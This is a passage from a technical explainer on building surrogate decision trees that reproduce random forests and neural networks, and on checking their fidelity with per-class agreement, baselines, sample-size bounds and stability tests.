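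Many of these leaves describe combinations of values that never occur, such as a male patient who is pregnant. The forest still gives a prediction for them, so an equivalent tree has to reproduce it. Pruning removes such leaves and makes the trees much smaller. Fidelity on the training data remains 100%, but the tree and the forest may now disagree elsewhere. On the breast cancer data, pruning lowered test accuracy from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned tree must have disagreed with the forest on at least 0.7% of test cases.

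Vidal and Ferry describe a middle course, requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs. The dynamic program can do this by working on a single box or on the parts of the grid that contain data. The guarantee then covers untested inputs in those regions, and the tree doesn't have to describe implausible inputs such as pregnant men.

Finding the shallowest tree took 39 seconds for breast cancer and less than a second for each of the other data sets. Minimizing leaves took 23 minutes for breast cancer. Running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so Vidal and colleagues also developed a faster version that does not guarantee minimal size but still matches the model exactly. In each region, it samples 1,000 cells and picks the split with the highest information gain. If all 1,000 cells have the same class, an integer-programming solver searches the region for a cell with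 another class. If the solver finds one, splitting continues. Otherwise, it proves that the whole region has one class, and the region becomes a leaf. The resulting trees were on average 23% deeper than the shallowest ones and had 20% more leaves than the smallest ones. This version took less than a minute on a data set with 50 features.

One could also simplify the forest first. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that reweights the trees of an ensemble, giving many of them a weight of zero, without changing any prediction. It repeatedly searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree and adds that input as a constraint, until none exists. Because the boundary stays the same, so does the smallest equivalent tree, but the remaining trees may have fewer thresholds, which would make the grid to search smaller.

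### Recovering the tree through counterfactuals

The born-again algorithm reads thresholds from the forest, so it needs access to the forest's internals. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal showed how an outsider could obtain an equivalent tree through queries alone. Their algorithm, TRA, needs an oracle that returns optimal counterfactuals as well as classes, because classes alone are not enough. An optimal counterfactual is the nearest input with a different class inside a chosen box. A bank would offer something similar if it told each rejected applicant the smallest change that would secure a loan.

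TRA works as follows.

1. Put the whole input space on a list as a single box.
2. Take a box from the list and query the class of its centre.
3. Request the nearest input in the box that has another class.
4. If one exists, split the box at the value of the feature that changed and put both parts on the list. If several features changed, split on each of them.
5. If none exists, turn the box into a leaf with the centre's class.
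6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Khouna and colleagues illustrate this on the unit square. The first centre is (0.5, 0.5), and the oracle returns (0.5, 0.4). These points differ only in $x_2$, so TRA splits $x_2$ at 0.4. The centre of the upper box is (0.5, 0.7), and the nearest input with another class lies at $x_1 = 0.7$, so TRA next splits $x_1$ there. These thresholds are exact, unlike those estimated from a sample.

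Recovering the L-shaped boundary with thresholds $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$ takes five requests to the oracle. Two reveal the thresholds, and three prove that the resulting boxes are leaves. 59 random queries could easily miss a small pocket of another class, but an optimal oracle would find it.

The guarantee depends on the oracle being optimal. If the oracle misses an existing counterfactual, TRA would label a mixed box homogeneous. Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, an optimization method that computes exact answers from the forest's internal structure. Someone with full access to the model therefore has to run the oracle, even if the person reconstructing the tree sees only its answers.

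The number of requests depends on the thresholds. With $s_j$ thresholds on feature $j$, their worst-case bound simplifies to

$$2\prod_j (s_j + 1) - 1.$$

TRA reaches this number when every cell of the grid becomes its own leaf, since it then makes one request per leaf and one per split. An algorithm given the model in advance would still need at least $2n + 1$ requests to confirm $n$ thresholds. With two features and nine thresholds each, TRA makes 199 requests in this case, compared with a minimum of 37. With five such features, it makes 199,999, compared with a minimum of 91. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that divides boxes in this way can guarantee a lower ratio of requests to the minimum.

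Their forests needed far fewer requests. The table shows averages for forests trained on the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants reoffended.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Requests to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Fidelity was 100% in every case. Each leaf takes one request, so the tree for the 50-tree forest had at most about 148 leaves, although the forest had over 9,000 nodes. Much of a large forest is redundant. But this data set has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so the grid is small. The experiment doesn't show how many requests a forest with dozens of continuous features would take.

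When Khouna and colleagues trained ordinary surrogates on counterfactuals, counterfactuals from a heuristic method usually gave higher fidelity than optimal ones for the same number of queries. They suggest this is because heuristic counterfactuals are more varied, whereas optimal ones all lie next to the boundary. TRA does benefit from optimality, because it uses the fact that no closer counterfactual exists.

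### Training the model to suit a tree

A neural network has no grid of thresholds to recover. But whoever trains it can favour networks that a small tree can describe. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, did this with tree regularization. They trained a network with weights $W$ to minimize

$$\text{prediction loss}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

$\Omega(W)$ is the average number of tests that an input passes through in a decision tree fitted to the network's current predictions. For example, if 30% of inputs reach a leaf after one test, 30% after two and 40% after three, $\Omega(W)$ is 2.1. A larger $\lambda$ favours networks with shorter trees.

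Neural networks learn by following the slope of the loss, but the penalty $\Omega$ has no useful slope, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged or alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to predict $\Omega$ from the weights and used its smooth output as the penalty.

They tested the method on medical records of patients with sepsis and HIV, among other data. Networks with tree regularization were easier to follow by hand than networks with the usual penalties on large weights, and predicted no worse. But the penalty favors short trees, which may not be faithful. On the chessboard, a greedy algorithm may stop at a single leaf, and the penalty would then be zero even though the tree has low fidelity. One therefore still has to measure fidelity after training.

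Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) avoided fitting trees during training by using L1-orthogonal regularization, which adds two penalties on the weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. The orthogonality penalty pushes the weight vectors of different units towards being at right angles to each other and having a length of one.

This combination suits univariate trees because the L1 penalty favours units that respond to a single input. Among weight vectors of length one, for example, the absolute values of (1, 0) sum to 1, while those of (0.71, 0.71) sum to 1.41. The orthogonality penalty stops the L1 penalty from shrinking all weights to zero. Together they encourage axis-parallel boundaries but do not guarantee them, because later layers can still combine the units into a slanted boundary.

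In their experiments, this preserved the networks' accuracy, and small trees matched the networks more closely than they did under other penalties. The surrogate is still an ordinary univariate tree, so it is just as easy to read. But it describes the newly trained network, so if a bank already uses another model, the tree is little help in explaining the decisions the bank has been making.

### More than one threshold in a test

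If the original model has to stay as it is, one can change the tree. The mildest change is to allow m-of-n tests, as TREPAN does. They help most when a model adds up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose it predicts class 1 whenever at least five of nine yes-or-no features are present. A single five-of-nine test can express this rule, while a univariate tree needs 252 leaves because each sequence of answers that settles the prediction needs its own leaf.

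The rule is short, but a path through the tree no longer shows which conditions an input met. An input can meet exactly five of the nine in 126 ways. The test also weights all nine conditions equally, so it fits less well if the model weights them very differently.

A decision diagram can express the same rule with univariate tests. It is like a tree, but its branches can merge again. Vidal and Ferry note that this makes diagrams compact for chessboard-like patterns and for rules that count conditions. In the five-of-nine example, only the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers so far matter, so a diagram needs 25 tests, while the tree needs 251. The drawback is that many paths lead to the same node, so a prediction no longer comes with a single list of conditions, although a reader can still follow one input from top to bottom.

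In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) build trees in which each node applies a curve, or "shape function", to one feature and sends the input left or right depending on whether the result is above zero. A single node could therefore separate people under 25 or over 70 from everyone in between, which takes two ordinary splits. In their toy example, an ordinary tree needs six splits and theirs needs two. They also prove that the saving in splits has no upper limit, because a model's prediction can alternate any number of times along one feature.

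The reader has to interpret a small graph at each node instead of a threshold. This may be easier than following a long path that keeps returning to the same feature. But a curve over one feature can't make the boundary slant. The diagonal requires Upadhya and Cohen's second version, in which a node may use any function of two features. A heat map can display such a node, with one feature along each axis. Upadhya and Cohen developed these trees for predicting true labels, so their results do not show how faithful the trees would be as surrogates.

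### Oblique splits and exact conversion of a network

An oblique split avoids the staircase, but the reader has to interpret a weighted sum, which gets harder with more features. The meaning of "income minus debt at most 25" is obvious, unlike that of a sum of 20 features in different units. Upadhya and Cohen therefore single out methods that limit each oblique split to two features, because readers can still draw such a split.

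With enough oblique splits, a tree can compute the same function as a neural network whose hidden units use ReLU, which outputs a unit's input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the tree has tested which units are active, meaning that their output is above zero, the rest of the calculation is linear, so the tree can finish by comparing linear scores.

Take a network with two hidden units,

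$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1),$$

that predicts class 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.2. If $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, only the first unit is active, and the network predicts class 1 when $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 0.2. If $x_2 - x_1$ is positive, only the second is active, and the condition is $x_2 - x_1 > 0.2$. If neither is positive, the score is zero and the class is 0. Both units can never be active together, so that branch is empty. The tree reproduces both of the network's slanted boundaries exactly.

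EC-DT, the exact method of Nguyen and colleagues, does this layer by layer. It adds a test for each hidden unit, works out the linear formula for each branch, and removes rules whose conditions contradict each other. However, the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every hidden unit. For networks trained on particle-collision data, the conversion took 2 seconds with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes with 20, and about 24 days with 30.

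The rules are also long, because each has a condition for every hidden unit. One EC-DT rule for recognizing human skin in images contains 11 inequalities, each on a weighted sum of blue, green and red. Nguyen and colleagues made this rule somewhat easier to read by fixing red at 255 and mapping the blue and green values it covers. With dozens of features, no such map would show the whole rule.

For a larger network, one can convert only the branch that a particular input follows, which took 0.0035 seconds on average. The branch gives the exact conditions under which the network applies the same linear formula as it does to that input. This local explanation matches the network exactly within its region but does not describe the rest of the boundary.

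*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that avoids creating most of the empty branches. Before each split, it solves small linear programs to check that both outcomes are possible in the current region. The check helps because most on-off patterns never occur when a network has few inputs. Thirty hidden units have about a billion possible patterns, but if they form a single layer over two inputs, their boundaries are thirty lines, which divide the plane into at most 466 regions.

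Chang and colleagues prove that when the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed, the size of their tree grows at most polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The exponent increases with the numbers of inputs and layers, so the method suits networks with few inputs. They applied it to two-input controllers that drive a car up a hill and four-input controllers that balance a pole. Every conversion took less than a minute.

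An equivalent tree can be useful even if it is far too large to read. These trees were meant to let a computer verify the controllers. Checking whether the car would always reach the top was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network, while the speed-up for the pole was at most twofold.

### A univariate tree over hidden units

Extended C-Net, the second method of Nguyen and colleagues, gives up exactness for a smaller tree. It proceeds in four steps.

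1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Fit an ordinary univariate tree that predicts the network's class from those outputs.
3. Use the network's weights to translate each threshold on a hidden unit into an inequality on the original features.
4. Add the conditions under which the units in earlier layers are active, since the translation depends on them.

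In the example with two hidden units, the fitted tree could first test whether $h_1$ exceeds 0.2 and then whether $h_2$ does. These tests are equivalent to testing whether $x_1 - x_2 > 0.2$ and whether $x_2 - x_1 > 0.2$. The tree needs only three leaves and no separate tests for which units are active.

The method works well when a few thresholds on the network's hidden units are enough to separate the classes. The limit on univariate splits still applies, but to the hidden units instead of the original features. If the boundary depends on a sum of two hidden units that are often active together, the tree again has to approximate a slanted line with a staircase. The thresholds are also estimated from a sample, so they may be slightly off.

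A reader learns little from the tree over hidden units alone, because "unit 3 above 0.2" has no meaning outside the network. Step 3 restores the original features, but each condition then combines many of them. One condition in the skin example is $-0.47\,\text{blue} + 1.51\,\text{green} + 0.04\,\text{red} > -5.23$. Even an expert on skin colour would struggle to say whether this is sensible.

### Simple models in the leaves

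The last option keeps univariate splits but replaces the single prediction in each leaf with a simple model, usually a linear one. In such a model-based tree, the splits determine where each model applies, and the boundary inside a leaf can be slanted. A single leaf with the rule "class 1 if $x_1 - x_2$ is above zero" reproduces the diagonal boundary exactly.

Curved boundaries also become much easier to approximate. Take the quarter circle again, with points in a narrow band around it. If we divide it into ten vertical strips and draw a straight line in each, the lines misclassify about 1% of the points, compared with about 11% for a staircase with ten leaves. Doubling the number of strips cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the number of stairs halves it.

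*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms for growing these trees: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. SLIM tries every possible split and keeps the one that gives the best-fitting linear models. The other three use a statistical test to choose a feature, then look for a threshold on it. The original models predicted numbers, so the researchers measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the original model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

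In one experiment, the effect of $x_2$ depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether $x_1$ was above its mean. The four combinations gave $x_2$ slopes of $-8$, 0, 8 and 16. Under their least strict stopping rule, SLIM and GUIDE used exactly four leaves in every run to describe a boosted-tree model of these data. MOB and CTree tended to split on $x_2$ itself, which produced many more leaves and lower fidelity.

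Another experiment used data generated, apart from a little noise, by

$$y = x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3,$$

with all features spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The slope of $x_2$ is $4 + 3x_3$, so it changes continuously with $x_3$, and no finite number of leaves can capture it exactly. If a tree divides $x_3$ into $k$ equal intervals and fits the best linear model in each, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.15}{k^2}.$$

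This gives an $R^2$ of 0.963 for two leaves and 0.999 for 16. SLIM's results for a linear model with the correct interaction were almost identical, with the same $R^2$ values at about two and about 16 leaves. Here two leaves would be enough for most purposes, and the other 14 mainly make the tree harder to read.

A model-based tree is harder to read than an ordinary one. A leaf no longer has a single class, so the reader cannot get the prediction from the path alone and has to calculate a weighted sum for each input. Comparing two leaves means comparing two sets of coefficients. With four leaves and three features, this is easy, and the tree may be more informative than a long staircase of splits. Herbinger and colleagues warn that legibility declines very quickly as the number of regions grows. For smooth interactions, they recommend also considering models without splits, such as a sum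 of functions that each use one or two features.

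## How is the tree's agreement with the original model checked?

The last step in making a surrogate tree is to give the tree and the original model the same inputs and count how often their predictions agree. These inputs must not have been used to grow the tree, so they are either set aside beforehand or generated afterwards.

For $n$ test inputs, the estimated fidelity is the share on which the tree $g$ and the model $f$ agree:

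$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. Neither growing nor testing the tree requires true labels. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, studied formulas, rather than trees, as surrogates for models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They compared each formula with its model on 7,686 patients who joined the trial later than the training patients. The comparison needed only the patients' clinical records, not their outcomes.

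### Agreement class by class

A single percentage can hide poor agreement on a rare class, as when a bank tests a surrogate tree on 1,000 applicants and the bank's model predicts default for only 50 of them.

| | Tree predicts default | Tree predicts repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts default | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model predicts repay | 10 | 940 | 950 |

The two agree on 970 applicants, so fidelity is 97%. Per-class agreement is the share of inputs in one of the model's classes that the tree puts in the same class:

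$$\hat{F}_c = \frac{\text{inputs that both assign to } c}{\text{inputs that the model assigns to } c}.$$

The tree agrees with the model on 98.9% of the applicants the model labels "repay" but on only 60% of those it labels "default". The model would turn down the applicants in the second group, and those are probably the decisions the bank most needs to explain.

Per-class agreement ignores the ten applicants whom the tree wrongly sends to "default". The F1 score, which Bastani and colleagues used for their two-class problems, counts both kinds of error:

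$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{both}}{2 \times \text{both} + \text{model only} + \text{tree only}}.$$

Here "both" is the number of inputs that the model and the tree both assign to the class, and the other two terms are the numbers of inputs that only one of them assigns to it. F1 is $60/(60 + 20 + 10) = 0.67$ for "default" and 0.98 for "repay", so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which class it is for.

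### Comparison with a one-leaf tree

A tree with a single leaf that always predicts "repay" would agree with this bank's model on 950 of the 1,000 applicants. It has 95% fidelity and describes nothing about the boundary. The real tree's 97% should be judged against this baseline. Of the 5 points between the one-leaf tree and perfect agreement, it gains 2, so it closes 40% of the gap:

$$\frac{\hat{F} - F_0}{1 - F_0} = \frac{0.97 - 0.95}{1 - 0.95} = 0.4,$$

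where $F_0$ is the fidelity of the one-leaf tree. If the model had divided the applicants evenly, the same 97% would have closed 94% of the gap.

Burger proposes a general version of this calculation, called Target-Model Skill. It takes a measure of disagreement $D$ and any reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill}(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}.$$

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the reference. If $D$ is the share of disagreements and $r$ is the one-leaf tree, the skill is again $1 - 0.03/0.05 = 0.4$.

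In Burger's experiment with local surrogates for a neural network, $D$ was the mean squared difference in probabilities and the reference was a constant probability. The average skill score was 0.74 over the full neighbourhoods but 0.26 close to the points being explained. The raw disagreement was only twice as large close to those points, so the skill score shows the surrogates' weakness there more clearly.

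The surrogate can also be compared with a tree of the same size trained on the true labels, which is a stricter reference than a constant prediction. The difference in fidelity would show how much of the surrogate's fidelity comes from relabelling the data with the model's predictions, the effect that Dancey measured for ExTree.

### Comparing scores instead of classes

Many classifiers return a probability, and a surrogate tree can be fitted to it by giving each leaf a number instead of a class. The usual measure of agreement is then

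$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g(x_i) - f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the model's average output on the test inputs. This is Burger's skill score with $\bar{f}$ as the reference, so $R^2$ has a baseline built in. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses it to score tree-based local surrogates on inputs generated around the case to be explained.

$R^2$ and fidelity can differ widely. Suppose a model gives half of all applicants a 0.9 probability of repaying and the other half 0.6. A one-leaf tree that always returns 0.75 has an $R^2$ of zero because it reproduces none of the variation. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the tree and the model both predict "repay" for everyone, so fidelity is 100%. Someone who wants to know where the predicted class changes should therefore report fidelity, even if the tree was fitted to probabilities.

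Software may also define $R^2$ slightly differently. R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model*, the manual page for a function that fits surrogate trees, defines it as one minus the ratio of the variance of the differences between the two models' predictions to the variance of the original model's predictions. A constant error has no variance, so if a tree's probabilities were all 0.2 too high, this $R^2$ would still be 1, even though the tree would put every input with an original probability between 0.3 and 0.5 on the wrong side of 0.5. With several classes, the function reports one value per class. Its trees have a maximum depth of two by default, which limits them to four leaves, so we can expect low values for complicated models.

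Reporting an average error in the original units also helps. Liu and Yang had a large language model write surrogate formulas for 32 clinical models. The average $R^2$ was 0.976, and the mean absolute difference was 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't). For the neural networks alone, the average $R^2$ was 0.941 and the mean absolute difference was 0.269. An error of 0.269 can change a predicted risk of 50% to about 57%, and a doctor might consider that difference large despite the high $R^2$.

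The study also used a stronger baseline than a constant, a simpler 42-term formula that an analyst might write. This formula reached an average $R^2$ of 0.959. The language model's formulas, with a median of 128 terms, explained only about two-fifths of the remaining variation.

### How many test inputs are needed?

An estimate of fidelity from a finite sample has a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality limits it without any assumptions about the model or the tree. If the $n$ test inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution, and $F$ is the tree's true fidelity on that distribution, then

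$$P\big(|\hat{F} - F| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to the accepted risk $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.05, so $n$ is $3.689/0.0008$, or about 4,600.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Test inputs needed |
|---|---|
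| 5 points | 738 |
| 2 points | 4,612 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |

These numbers are conservative because the inequality has to hold for every value of $F$, and a share close to 100% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. If fidelity is about 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 2 points with only about 460 inputs.

The same calculation applies to each class separately. In the bank's test, the 60% agreement on "default" comes from only 50 applicants, which gives a margin of 19 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would require about 92,000 applicants if the model predicts default for 5% of them. The bank could instead keep generating plausible applicants and querying the model until it had enough predicted defaults.

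Inputs used to grow the tree do not count towards $n$. Hoeffding's inequality requires a tree that was fixed before the test inputs were drawn, but the algorithm chose this tree, from far more than 20 candidates, because it fits the training inputs. Even if one grows only 20 trees of different sizes and keeps the one that does best on a shared set of held-out inputs, guaranteeing the 2-point margin for that tree takes about 8,400 inputs instead of 4,600, because all 20 estimates have to be within the margin at once.

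The original model's training inputs are also a poor test, even if they weren't used to fit the tree. A model that has memorized some of them may classify them differently from new inputs nearby.

### Fidelity and tree size

A larger tree can follow the model more closely, so a fidelity figure should be reported with the size of the tree. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) describes a tool that lets users trade fidelity for a smaller tree, or the reverse. Users can move a slider to cut the tree back to the level that gives the desired fidelity, or click on a node to collapse everything below it and update the fidelity score. The table shows some of the paper's results on a credit-risk data set.

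| Original model | Maximum depth | Nodes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6 | 111 | 94.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 12 | 353 | 100.0% |
| Linear discriminant | 6 | 113 | 95.4% |
| Linear discriminant | 13 | 271 | 100.0% |
| Neural network | 6 | 101 | 94.2% |
| Neural network | 14 | 325 | 100.0% |

Accepting 5 or 6 points less fidelity makes the trees less than half as large, but they still have over 50 leaves, which is a lot to read.

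The 100% fidelity figures probably describe the data that the trees were grown on, since Di Castro and Bertini mention no held-out inputs. A linear discriminant's boundary is flat and normally slanted. No univariate tree can match a slanted boundary everywhere, but one that keeps splitting can match it on any finite set of points. On new applicants, fidelity would be lower, and the largest trees might gain less over the smaller ones.

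One can plot each tree's held-out fidelity against its size and discard every tree that another tree beats. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) calls a tree Pareto-optimal if no other tree is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Proving this over all possible trees is slow, so the paper's method first searches for good candidates, then uses a logic solver to check that no tree within a chosen distance of each candidate, in fidelity and readability, improves on it. The user still has to decide how much fidelity to give up for a simpler tree.

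### What fidelity implies about accuracy

The earlier bound on the difference between the tree's accuracy and the model's also gives a minimum for the tree's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(g) \ge \text{accuracy}(f) + \text{fidelity}(g) - 1.$$

If the bank's model is 92% accurate and the tree has 97% fidelity, the tree is at least 89% accurate. It would be 89% accurate if the model were right every time the two disagreed. Trees usually do better than this minimum because the model is wrong in some of those cases. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, the network was 84.5% accurate and the trees had 94.1% fidelity, which gives a minimum of 78.6%, but the trees were 81.8% accurate.

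If the 97% fidelity estimate has a sampling margin of error of 2 points, the tree's guaranteed accuracy falls to 87%, and any uncertainty about the model's accuracy lowers it further. Fidelity and accuracy must also be measured on the same distribution, so fidelity on uniformly generated applicants can't be combined with accuracy on real ones.

### Which inputs to test on

The same tree can have very different fidelity on different test inputs. In the earlier example of a model with the diagonal boundary $x_1 = x_2$, each leaf of the best 50-leaf surrogate tree covers a stretch of the diagonal 0.02 wide.

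| Test inputs | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly, but none with $\lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert < 0.02$ | 100% |
| Spread evenly over the whole square | 99% |
| Spread evenly over the band $\lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert < 0.02$ | 75% |

All of the tree's errors lie in the band, which covers 4% of the square. The errors cover 1% of the square, or about a quarter of the band.

Real inputs are the natural choice for estimating how often the tree and the model would agree in use, but they provide little information about regions where such inputs are rare. Uniform inputs cover the whole space, but most of them may be implausible. A tree grown on uniform inputs can also have branches that few or no real inputs reach. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, fitted trees to models of Boston house prices using inputs spread evenly over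 the range of the data. In one tree, a node two splits from the top covered only 1.2% of the real houses, and another tree had two branches that contained none.

Comparing the tree with the model at points near the boundary tests whether the tree's thresholds are in the right place. Bisection between two inputs with different predicted classes can find such points. Burger instead queried a fine grid and kept the points where the network's predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Results should state the width of the band around the boundary that the points come from, because fidelity depends on it. In the diagonal example, fidelity falls towards 50% as the band narrows, because close to the boundary each leaf is right on one side and wrong on the other.

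Overall agreement is an average across regions, each weighted by its share of the test points, so a region with few points has little effect on it. In Burger's test, only 4.3% of the test points fell in the innermost region around the explained point. If that is the region of interest, agreement there has to be measured separately, as it does for a single leaf.

Generated inputs may also be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features from US census records, and 73% of the results broke a physical constraint. Most had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Both values are zero for many people, and symmetric noise makes a zero negative half the time, so at least one value becomes negative in three out of four of these cases. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Drawing whole records from the 150 most similar real people avoided the problem entirely,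 but it doesn't test the model on combinations of values missing from the data.

### A copied feature

Suppose a model predicts class 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.5 and ignores $x_2$. In the available data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, perhaps because two departments recorded the same income. Both features then give a tree-learning algorithm the same gain, so it may split on $x_2$ and produce a tree that predicts class 1 when $x_2$ exceeds 0.5.

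This tree has 100% fidelity on the data. Testing it on more held-out records would not reveal the mistake, since the two features are equal in those as well. If the features instead vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the tree and the model agree only when both values are above 0.5 or both are below, each of which happens a quarter of the time. Fidelity is then 50%, no better than that of a one-leaf tree.

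Each figure is correct for its own distribution. The tree predicts the model's answers perfectly as long as the two features remain equal, but it splits on the wrong feature. If the bank changed how one department records income, the tree would start to mispredict the model's answers, even though the model's rule stayed the same.

Detecting such an error requires inputs in which the features differ. Shuffling the $x_2$ column of the test data is enough. *Unifying VXAI*, a review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes a more direct test for rules, which changes an input so that it breaks the rule's conditions and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Here, lowering $x_2$ from 0.8 to 0.2 while keeping $x_1$ fixed changes the tree's prediction but never the model's. The review also describes a test that compares a surrogate's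 fidelity before and after small changes to the inputs. A large drop suggests that the surrogate matches the model only on the data at hand.

Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features cause a milder form of the same problem. If $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in 98% of cases and is independent of it in the rest, the tree that uses $x_2$ still has 99% fidelity. When gain is calculated from exact areas, $x_1$ scores slightly higher (0.50 against 0.48), so the algorithm would choose $x_1$ given a large sample. A small sample might contain no case in which the two features fall on opposite sides of 0.5, and their gains would then be equal.

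### A tree for controlling a power grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) show how much the choice of measure matters. They trained a neural network by trial and error to run a simulated power grid with 14 substations. At each step, the network rates 219 possible actions, most of which change how lines and other equipment are connected. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves to the network's choices in stressed states, where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit.

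On test states, the tree chose the network's top-rated action 78.3% of the time, which is fidelity in the usual sense, with actions as classes. The tree's action was among the network's three top-rated actions in 99.9% of states. This second figure measures whether the tree avoids actions that the network rates poorly, which would be useful to an operator who accepts any reasonable action. It does not show that the tree reproduces the network's decisions, because second and third choices count as successes.

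Both figures need a baseline, because the network uses a few actions very often. Dmitruka and Freivalds report that the tree's largest leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always prescribes the same reconfiguration of substation 8. If the test states are distributed the same way, a one-leaf tree that always prescribed this action would differ from the full 100-leaf tree in at most 10.4% of states. It would therefore match the network's first choice in at least 67.9% of states and one of its top three in at least 89.5%. The full tree would then close at most about a third of the gap between the one-leaf tree and perfect first-choice agreement.

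The training labels may have lowered fidelity. For each state, the researchers recorded three actions sampled from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. They suggest this explains why a random forest, which can represent more complicated boundaries, matched the network's first choice in only 63.3% of states. Labelling each state with the network's top-rated action would have removed this noise.

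The tree also seems to use different information than the network does. The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree's depended mainly on how equipment was connected. As with the copied feature, the two kinds of information may be correlated in the collected states but not in others. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree's rules may work poorly if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

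When each controlled the grid by itself, the tree kept it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. This is a good result for a controller, but it isn't evidence of fidelity, because a tree that copied the network perfectly would have made the same mistakes. Small disagreements also accumulate in control problems. Each different action leads to a different next state, so the tree may soon face situations that the network never reached and that the test set does not contain.

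### Do repeated extractions give the same tree?

Most extraction methods generate inputs at random, so running one twice on the same model can give two different trees. If one tree splits first on income and the other on debt, a reader should not conclude much from either tree.

Bastani and colleagues used each method to extract ten trees from their random forest for diabetes risk. They compared every pair node by node and calculated the share of corresponding nodes that tested the same feature at the same threshold.

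| Generated inputs per split | Their method | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

More inputs made the trees more stable, as expected from the convergence theorem, but even with 20,000 inputs per split, a third of the nodes differed between two runs. With rejection sampling, stability hardly improved because few of the sampled inputs reach the deeper nodes.

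Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, turned stability into a condition for splitting. At each node, their algorithm compares the best split with its rivals and estimates the chance that a fresh sample would reverse the order. If the chance is too high, it generates more inputs. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the difference between the estimated gains of two splits, and $\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{n}$ the standard error of that difference with $n$ inputs. The number of inputs needed to keep the risk of a reversal below $\alpha$ is about

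$$n = 2\left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\hat{\sigma}}{\hat{\Delta}}\right)^2,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The factor of 2 is there because the present sample and the fresh one both vary. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat{\sigma} = 0.3$ and a difference of 0.01, this gives about 3,000 inputs. Halving the difference to 0.005 quadruples the number to about 12,000. With more than one rival, the algorithm adds up the risks. Two splits with exactly equal gains, like those on the copied feature, would never pass, so the algorithm stops at a fixed limit and takes whichever split is ahead.

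The limit on inputs per split often has to be very high. In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues extracted 100 trees from the same random forest at each of three limits. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million. They also extracted trees from a forest trained on 836 people to diagnose depression from 88 questions. With up to 500,000 inputs per split, 86 of 100 runs gave the same tree. That tree uses at most five questions per person and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time.

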